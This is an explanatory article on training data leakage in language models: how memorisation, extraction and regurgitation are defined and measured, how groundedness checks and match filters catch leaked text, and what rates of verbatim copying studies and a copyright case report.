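# Training data leakage in language model responses and filtering by groundedness checks

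## Where the words in a response come from

Training data leakage occurs when a language model's response contains text or personal details from its training data that nobody supplied with the question. For example, a chatbot might recite a page of a novel or give out a stranger's email address from an old archive of messages. Companies often filter responses before they reach the user. One such filter, the groundedness check, compares a response with a set of source documents and flags whatever the documents do not support. Vendors built it to stop invented facts, but it can also stop some leaks, because the documents do not support a memorised email address either. Which leaks it stops depends on where each part of a response came from. A language model can draw only on its weights and its input.

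### How a model produces text

A large language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any input, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a". A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the input, and the calculation runs again on the longer text.

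A model's output depends on the decoding rule as well as the weights. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output (small hardware effects aside). Most products instead sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of a model that may continue "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next, although its weights have not changed.

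The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here q is the probability of one token given everything before it. The product of these probabilities shrinks fast: a 50-token passage will turn up less than once in a quadrillion attempts if every token has a probability of 0.5, and about 60% of the time if every token has a probability of 0.99. A model that reliably reproduces a long text must therefore put nearly all its probability on the right token at nearly every step. Lemley and Cooper show this happening with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. After the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the next token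 in the first *Harry Potter* book is by far the most probable at each step.

The weights get their values in training. In pre-training, an algorithm processes a vast body of text, much of it scraped from the web, and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of text chosen for some purpose, such as a hospital's case notes or a company's support tickets. In another stage, called alignment, developers turn the raw text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions and usage policies. All of these stages change the weights, but none stores the documents as a database would. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build a model typically cannot say which documents it has retained, or where in the weights they are.

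Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes a model's input without changing its weights. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for a groundedness check in the company's Azure cloud, recommends RAG for private data and for information newer than the model's training data. The retrieved passages, the user's prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation make up the supplied context.

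A language model computes every token from both its weights and the supplied context, and the output doesn't indicate which of them a given detail came from. A phone number copied from a retrieved page looks the same as one reproduced from training data or one the model put together by chance.

### Memorisation, extraction, regurgitation and leaks

Writers have used "memorisation" to mean several different things, and Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay partly to distinguish them. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction is when a user intentionally makes the model output such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Every extraction is therefore a regurgitation,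 and every regurgitation is evidence of memorisation, but a model may also have memorised a text that no prompt has yet led it to output.

Memorisation is a property of the model, fixed when training ends, while extraction and regurgitation happen when someone uses it. A filter on the output can prevent a regurgitation, but the text stays in the weights, and a later prompt may elicit it in a form the filter misses.

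The definition also leaves out most of what a model learns. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the boundary with two generated pictures. Researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainy, slightly shifted copy of one photograph in its training set, which counts as memorisation. Another generator, DALL·E 3, produced a picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but the picture does not count because it copies no existing image. Similarly, a language model that gives Paris as the capital of France has learnt this from many documents and need not be reproducing any of them.

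Definitions of memorization vary. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists some that require a word-for-word match, others that allow small edits, and one that compares a model trained on a given item with a model trained without it.

A leak is training data that appears in a response and was not in the input the model received for that response. Without the condition about the input, text copied from the prompt would be wrongly counted as leaked. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a user who types the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* into a prompt and asks a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot will do so, and the sentence is almost certainly in its training data, but it has only copied the sentence from its input.

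The same thing happens less visibly in real measurements. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested three open models whose training data include emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The researchers searched the responses for 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers taken from those emails. Many of the test conversations opened with the first words of a real Enron message, which contained about four of the addresses on average. The researchers therefore discarded any item that was in the model's input at that turn, which removed 29% to 53% of the raw matches in the main experiment. This rule is cautious, since a model may have memorised an address that is also in the prompt, and no one can tell from the response whether the model recalled the address or copied it.

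Length also matters, because short strings recur by coincidence. Cooper puts the field's usual minimum for claiming extraction at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. On Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from within it. An email address is far shorter than 37 words, so for personal details researchers instead look for exact matches with a list of real ones. Even an exact match is not conclusive, because many companies build email addresses from names by a fixed pattern, which a model could follow without having memorised the address.

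Leaks matter for privacy, for copyright and for the confidentiality of fine-tuning data. On privacy, the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke* (2026), an article by Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review*, describes a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. Google's generative AI had reportedly misdirected them. A wrong number like this might come from the model's weights, a retrieved page or chance, but the harm is the same. On copyright, Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits against generative AI, a growing number of them about outputs, and courts in Germany and England have already disagreed on whether a model itself contains copies of its training works. Fine-tuning makes leaks more serious because organisations fine-tune on material they would never publish.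 *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in fine-tuned models, lists patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates than models that had not been fine-tuned. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may reduce memorisation but does not eliminate the risk.

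### Support and resemblance

Any piece of a response, whether a sentence or a phone number, may be supported by the supplied context, present in the training data, both, or neither.

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the supplied context** | A user types in the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and the chatbot repeats it on request. | A bank's assistant gives the $10 monthly account fee from a price list written after the model's training. |
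| **Not supported by the supplied context** | Llama 3.1 70B receives a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter* and produces the rest of the book. | Llama 3.1 70B receives the opening of the novel *Sandman Slim* and produces a story of its own. |

Lemley and Cooper describe how the *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* continuations came from the same model and procedure. Both books were in the training data, but the model never reproduced the text of *Sandman Slim* and instead wrote plausible prose in a similar voice. The invented passage still names the book's hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt. One response can therefore mix memorised and invented material, so the table applies to the pieces of a response, not to the whole.

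Most leaks are content in the training data that the supplied context does not support. But the context can also support a leaked sentence, because support depends on the sentence's meaning rather than its wording. For example, if a retrieved document gives the date of a battle, the model might state that date in a sentence it memorised from an encyclopaedia. The wording is then a leak even though the document supports the claim.

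A groundedness check tests only whether the source text supports a response. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a check sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines any new information in a response as ungrounded. In its example, the source gives the capitals of the United Kingdom and Japan, and the check should reject the response that the capital of Japan is London. By the same rule, it should reject the response that the capital of France is Paris, which is true but not in the source. The check uses the source, the user's question and the response, but not the training data.

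Groundedness differs from some other ways of defining a "hallucination", the usual word for a model's invented content. An older convention, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces to work on summarising and similar tasks, separates responses that contradict their source from responses that the source cannot verify. A groundedness check should flag both. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, instead measures one class of hallucination against the model's training data. By that measure, a paragraph recited exactly from the training data is not a hallucination. A groundedness check would flag the same paragraph if the source documents did not contain it, which is why a tool made to catch invented facts is relevant to leaks.

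A training-data match filter checks whether a response resembles known material. Microsoft's *protected material* service, for example, scans a model's output for song lyrics, news articles, recipes, selected web pages and code shared on GitHub. It compares the output with an index of works that someone might object to seeing copied, not with the model's training data or the documents supplied with the question. The code index only covers material up to April 6, 2023. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists this service and groundedness detection as separate features of the same product.

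Each of the two filters can flag text that the other passes. If a news assistant retrieves an article and quotes 300 characters of it word for word, the quotation is fully grounded, but the match filter should flag it because Microsoft classes more than 200 characters taken verbatim from a news article as harmful. If the assistant then adds a reporter's private email address, memorised in training and absent from the article, the groundedness check should flag the address as unsupported. The match filter should not flag it, because it does not cover private email addresses.

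A flag from either filter also doesn't identify the source of the flagged text. The operator does not learn whether an email address rejected by a groundedness check belongs to a real person or was made up by the model, or whether a newspaper paragraph found by a match filter came from the weights or from a retrieved document. To count leaks properly, Khaderi and colleagues needed both a list of items known to be in the training data and a search of everything the model had received at that turn. The operator of a RAG system can always do the search, but the list is harder to get because, as Cooper and Grimmelmann note, even researchers often do not know what a commercial model was trained on.

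## How a model comes to repeat training text, and how this is measured

Because token probabilities multiply, a model reproduces a long passage only if nearly every token in it is highly probable, which is rare in new prose. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate the threshold for a 50-token passage that a model produces at least once in a thousand tries, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The passage's tokens must have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87, and at most three of them can have a probability as low as 0.1.

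A model learns to repeat a passage gradually. Each time it trains on the passage, the passage's tokens become slightly more probable, and training on the text that follows then shifts the weights in a different direction. If the passage appears often enough and the model is large enough, its probability can end up close to one. This is more likely if the passage was easy to predict to begin with.

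### The prefix test

Researchers mostly measure memorisation with a test called discoverable extraction. They split a 100-token passage from the training data in half, give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), and have it generate the next 50 by greedy decoding. The passage counts as memorised only if every generated token matches the second half (the target). The memorisation rate is the share of sampled passages that count as memorised.

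The lengths are a convention. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each half, and raises the question of whether such a strict test gives a robust definition. The study also excludes code, much of which is boilerplate, and repetitive passages, because a model can complete such text without having memorised it.

Few users would type 50 tokens of a training document into a chatbot. The rate from a prefix test therefore shows what a model can reproduce under favourable conditions, but it is a poor measure of how often ordinary conversations contain leaks. The test also requires access to the training data, so most published figures come from open models such as OLMo 2 and the Pythia research models.

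### Repetition, model size and prefix length

The best-known results date from 2022. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran the test on GPT-Neo, four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the individual weights). They drew their passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection behind these models, and deliberately over-represented long passages and ones that recur. They found three relations that are roughly log-linear, meaning that the share of memorised passages rises by a constant amount each time some factor is multiplied by a constant:

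- **Model size.** A model with ten times the parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Repetition.** Passages that occurred only a few times in the data rarely came out, while passages that occurred hundreds of times often did.
- **Prefix length.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token one.

Unlike the other two factors, prefix length has no effect on the model's weights. A longer prefix only gives the model a better cue, so some memorized passages stay hidden until a prompt happens to match a long stretch of the original text.

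Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, which could explain the effect of size without any memorisation. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family with different training data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The absolute figures are high because the sample was skewed. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile.

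These relations were less regular in other model families. Carlini and colleagues found the same trend with size in Meta's OPT models, but even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different collection, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. In T5, passages that occurred about 140 times were reproduced more often than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, apparently because the first group was largely blank space. The log-linear curves therefore describe particular models and datasets, and are not a reliable way to predict a new model's leak rate. Still, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same log-linear rise with repetition and model size, and that structurally complex passages are harder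 to memorise when they occur only a few times.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, controlled how often passages were repeated, whereas these studies relied on the repetition already in the data. They trained pairs of models whose training data differed only in added material, including book passages and invented biographies, which they inserted between 1 and 256 times. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the models trained on more text memorised less, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the whole collection. A password that occurs once is therefore less likely to be memorised from a large collection than from a small one.

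Memorisation also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. The finished model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout. This is relevant to fine-tuning, which always comes late in training.

Copies of a passage can reinforce each other even when they differ. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in a model's training data and measured how well a test could tell planted passages from absent ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave 0.90. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only to 0.87, and replacing about a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single exact copy. Developers who delete only exact duplicates will miss such variants. This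 may partly explain why, in one of Carlini and colleagues' comparisons, deduplication helped with passages that had fewer than 35 copies, cutting the rate at which the model repeated them from 3.6% to 1.2%, but did not help with those that had more than 400.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models for one pass over a million short sequences and ran the 50-token test, excluding anything the model could complete before fine-tuning. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model memorised 0.015% of general web text but 4.1% of chatbot conversations and 4.6% of Enron emails. The researchers attribute the high rates largely to duplicated and templated text. In Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent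 between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data, so doubling the size multiplies the rate by about 1.3 to 1.8.

Borkar and colleagues could also predict which sequences a model would memorise, using only measurements of the model before fine-tuning. The 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk contained more than 90% of those the model later memorised from web text, but less than 10% of those from chatbot conversations. The method worked even after the researchers removed duplicates from the predictor's own data, so repetition is only part of the explanation. Some sequences were already close to predictable, and others became so after a single training step. The hardest to forecast were those that started out surprising and became predictable only slowly.

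### Repeated sampling

The prefix test gives the model a single greedy attempt, but users of most products can ask again and get a different answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of memorisation that the test misses. Under greedy decoding, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a target. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so the model output a different one, and the rest of the text diverged from the original. The test therefore counts the passage as not memorised, even though the model produces the entire target 16.2% of the time with ordinary sampling.

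It is more informative to compute the probability p of the target given the prefix. This takes a single pass through the model: the researchers feed in the whole passage, read off the probability of each target token and multiply. The chance that the target never appears in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many samples give a chance of at least c, one solves for n:

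n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Suppose a prompt elicits a phone number with a probability of 0.01. For a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least log(0.1) / log(0.99), or 229.1, so it takes 230 samples. At p = 0.001 it takes about 2,300, and for the passage with a probability of 16.2% it takes 14. Hayes and colleagues tested the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed with it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, multiplying together each token's probability at the step where the model recovers it.

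Measured this way, a model's extraction rate depends on how many samples one allows and how much certainty one requires. On 10,000 Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the targets under greedy decoding, and the figure levelled off at 9.04% with unlimited samples. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The standard test, which uses greedy decoding, therefore understates what a persistent person could extract. But if a passage counts only when it has an even chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples per prompt to approach its greedy rate, so the test also overstates what a user who asks once is likely to see.

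The greedy rate can also rank models incorrectly. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on these emails, yet GPT-Neo reproduces more of them at any given number of samples and level of certainty. For personal details, the larger sample counts seem to be the relevant ones, since someone who gets a phone number on the fortieth attempt can check it by calling.

### Near-verbatim copies

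Exact matching also misses near-copies. If a model reproduces a page but spaces one dash differently, the output doesn't count as a match, although a reader or a court would see the same page. Exact matches can be too rare to study, too. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found so few from 1-billion-parameter models that it compared the models by ROUGE-L instead, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, even with other words in between.

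Researchers usually identify near-verbatim copies by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and researchers might accept anything within five token edits of a 50-token target. This is easy to check with greedy decoding, which produces only one output. With sampling, researchers need the total probability of all acceptable variants, and there are far too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token target in at most two places. Estimating the total by sampling is also slow. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues say a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples for a passage that comes out once in a thousand tries.

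Their solution, decoding-constrained beam search, relies on the variants of a memorised passage being very probable themselves. The program builds continuations one token at a time. At each step it extends every partial continuation with each of its 40 most probable next tokens and keeps only the 20 most probable results. At the last step it returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some acceptable variants. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

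For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 passages of Wikipedia from its training data, the researchers report these rates:

| Method | Exact match | Up to 5 token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling, probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test (top left cell) finds fewer than a quarter of the passages that the most inclusive method finds. Looser criteria alone do not seem to explain the extra matches, because match rates for Wikipedia text newer than the model stayed near zero throughout.

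The gap widens in larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim measurement added 76 passages for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,606 for the 70-billion one. Four-fifths of those 1,606 could not have been produced exactly, because the sampling rule allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Many of the differences were trivial. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a close variant of a passage, such as one with "money— that" where the book has "money—that". The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained several editions of the novel. A filter that looks only for exact copies would miss such output.

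### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can also produce a text it has never seen, if the text is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, illustrates this with a published procedure for detecting memorisation. The procedure searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a target sentence, and treats success as a sign that the model memorised the sentence. On Llama 2 13B it succeeded with the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also succeeded with a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The procedure therefore cannot show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

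What is missing is a baseline. Hayes and colleagues had already made an informal comparison, in which Pythia 2.8B hardly ever reproduced emails from a collection outside its training data. Even when a 10% chance of success was enough and the number of samples was very large, the rate stayed below 1%, against more than 5% for the Enron emails. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns this sort of comparison into a formal test. For OLMo 2 32B, the researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of the model's training data and 5,000 similar ones from 2024, after it. They computed the probability of each target given its prefix. A passage s from the training data then gets the value

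(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. The researchers decide in advance how often they are willing to claim memorisation wrongly, say one time in a thousand, and make the claim only if the value is no higher than that. With 5,000 unseen passages the strictest possible level is 1 in 5,001. If a passage fails, the test supports no conclusion about it, because the model may still have memorised it in a way that this prefix does not bring out.

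Target length makes a large difference. With 10-token targets, greedy decoding completed 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of unseen ones (the baseline), which gives the 24% ratio already mentioned. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. When the researchers instead used sampling probabilities, allowed about one wrong claim in a thousand and subtracted the baseline, they found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token targets and 1.06% with 10-token targets.

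The guarantee depends on how well the unseen text matches the rest in style, format and difficulty. A single book has no population to sample from, so the researchers used a later book by the same author. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's training. They first removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have memorised. The most probable remaining 50-token stretch of the newer book then set the threshold for the older one.

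These thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for Llama 3.1 70B. By this standard the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only one stretch of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, however, a 95% chance of seeing a stretch at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples a second. With 100,000 samples per prompt, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* has at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim, and 18.7% near-verbatim. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts. The weights can encode more of a book than anyone could extract in practice, and a filter on responses has to deal only with text that the model will realistically produce.

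### Completing text that is not in the data

The comparison assumes that one can tell which texts were in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is difficult. Developers commonly check using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Under the paper's definition, a text belongs to a dataset if the two share at least one n-gram. The researcher chooses n, and setting it to the full length of the text requires an exact copy.

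The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model on what was left. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the model trained on the remaining data completed about 1%.

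The researchers searched the remaining data for a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of each one, which differed just enough that the filter missed them. One surviving sequence was the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". The sequences that survived the five-token filter were mostly patterns that a model can simply continue, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts. The researchers found no case of a model independently composing a substantial text that happened to match.

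They then produced the effect on purpose, using texts of about 1,000 characters that were too new to have been in the models' original training data. They created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text by replacing some tokens with random ones or scrambling the capitalization. No version shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word after fine-tuning on versions in which about half the tokens were random.

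Cooper and colleagues argue that reproducing a text can still be evidence of having trained on it. They say a near-duplicate in the training data effectively makes the text part of that data, so the surviving sequences were never unseen. Their own test treats a text as unseen only if nothing close to it is in the data. Most of the facts are not in dispute between the two papers, and the disagreement is largely about what "in the training data" should mean. The broader meaning makes more sense for leaks, since exposing a person's address does the same harm even if the training data punctuated it differently. For developers, the retraining experiment also means that deleting the exact text of a document does not guarantee that the next model cannot recite it.

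### Copies that string matching misses

Counting edits compares only the wording of two texts, however many edits are allowed. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one case, OLMo 2 13B produced a multiple-choice maths problem with the same question, working and answer as one in its training data, but with different numbers among the wrong options. The edit-based similarity was 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts such material at least tenfold. However, similar meaning is weaker evidence of repeated training text than a long exact match, because a model that has learnt a standard type of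 exercise will also write new examples that resemble old ones.

Personal facts can leak in a similar way. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies, and these models could still supply details from the biographies when asked newly worded questions. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when the question gave only the person's name. A search for long stretches of matching text would miss such a leak, though a search for a known phone number would catch it. They also found that whether a text counts as memorised can depend on the measure used. When news-like passages were inserted four times, their average probability was significantly higher than in a model that had not seen them, but exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 insertions.

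Computer code is the clearest case, since a programmer can rename every variable and rearrange the steps without changing what a program does. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for this by running the code. They selected functions (self-contained blocks of code) whose logic an owner might reasonably want to protect, and gave a model only the first line of each and some of the preceding code. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs. A function counts as functionally memorised, a broader sense of the word than exact or near-exact reproduction, if it meets three conditions:

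1. The two versions behave identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Their texts have little in common.
3. A reference model that has not had the same exposure to the function, usually an earlier version of the same model, does not produce an equivalent.

The last condition serves the same purpose as the unseen text in the Wikipedia comparison. It is needed because the reference models also sometimes wrote equivalent code, for up to 6.3% of the functions in one language.

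Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. In one example, the model completely restructured the program but reproduced the original function's values for particular cities. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 32B reproduced and the reference model did not. Two-thirds of the functions that text comparison did flag did not behave like the original.

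Functional copies seem to have a different cause from textual ones. In Python, the functions that the model reproduced in a new form had on average 83 others in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. Removing textual duplicates would leave most of these in place. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that their reference models are imperfect, because the models under test had also been trained on more code in general, so some of the apparent copying may be improved programming skill. Running the code also takes two to five minutes per function. Of the faster substitutes they tried, the best was a language model that judges whether two functions are equivalent. It found 68% of the functionally similar cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

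## What deployed models have reproduced

Most of the rates so far come from prefix tests on open research models. Companies train commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, and how much training text the chatbots reproduce depends heavily on the request. A chatbot asked for a tutorial may repeat a few stock phrases and copy some code, while chatbots asked to continue a famous novel have sometimes reproduced most of it.

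### Ordinary requests

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how much existing text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday prompts for 15 tasks, including short stories, tutorials, film reviews and encyclopaedia articles. None of these companies discloses its training data, so the researchers searched for matches in a 10-terabyte collection of web text that ended in March 2022. Their main measure, the overlap rate, is the share of a response's characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters found word for word in that collection. They did not count text the model could have copied from the prompt.

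The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. It was similar in about 73,000 real conversations with somewhat older models from two public datasets.

A fifty-character match is only about ten words long, and many of the matches are common phrases. Llama 3.1 8B generated "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Claude 3 Opus generated "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a few web pages. The overlap rate counts both, so it overstates memorisation. It also misses text copied from private sources or from pages newer than March 2022.

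Two comparisons suggest that chance does not fully explain the overlap. Models' news articles about events before their training cutoff had almost twice the overlap of their articles about later events. Human writing also overlapped less than model output on most of the same tasks, and the median human text had no 50-character match. Film reviews were the exception, with human overlap averaging above 7% because of plagiarism. Of the 135 human reviews that overlapped by at least 80%, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

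Overlap depended more on the task than on the model. Writing that explains or describes facts had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopaedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap, while half of the stories written for a fiction forum's prompts had none.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claims of extraction usually require at least 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, so most of the matches Aerni and colleagues counted would not qualify. But the extreme cases clearly would. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest matches contained code, although the prompts never explicitly asked for it. A few responses consisted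 almost entirely of existing text, often combined from several sources.

The researchers then added an instruction not to reproduce existing text. The average overlap rate fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. But the models still occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. Such an instruction seems to work best on short, familiar phrases, which do the least harm.

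Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose developers have published all the training data: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. They checked every response against the full training data rather than a stand-in. For OLMo 3, that data takes 52 terabytes to index. The table gives the share of responses that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Each range covers four pairings of a model with a training collection.

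| What the model received | Responses with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The researchers had removed any everyday or similar sentence that was itself in the training data, so the first two rows do not reflect prompts that happened to quote it. A sentence close to the training data led to more copying than an everyday one in all four pairings, but far less than a real opening. The models often copied the standard text of a genre, such as an open-access licence notice after an academic sentence.

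OLMo 3 with no prompt had the highest figure, 41.4%. The researchers inspected 100 such matches and found that 72 were coding exercises or other code. Much of the unprompted text was duplicated boilerplate of this kind, which is less sensitive than a private letter. But duplication doesn't fully explain the matches. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the training data, Comma still produced a long match in 6.6% of unprompted responses, compared with 5.1% after a real opening.

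The last two rows also show that the prefix test misses most copying, because it checks only whether the model continues the document it was given. The models did so in 1.0% to 2.2% of responses, but 9.0% to 13.6% of responses contained a long match with some training document. Most of the copied text therefore came from documents other than the one in the prompt.

All three are base models, which have had no alignment training. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the figures to chatbots, since alignment training could raise or lower the rate. One small check on chatbots points to low rates. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, had GPT models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, some of which dated from 2019 and were probably in the training data. Outside the abstracts, the new papers shared almost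 no 13-word sequences with the originals, so naming a document's topic and even its title was not enough to make the models reproduce its text.

The largest sample of real use comes from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other news publishers are pursuing against OpenAI and Microsoft. In January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation in the sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 instances.

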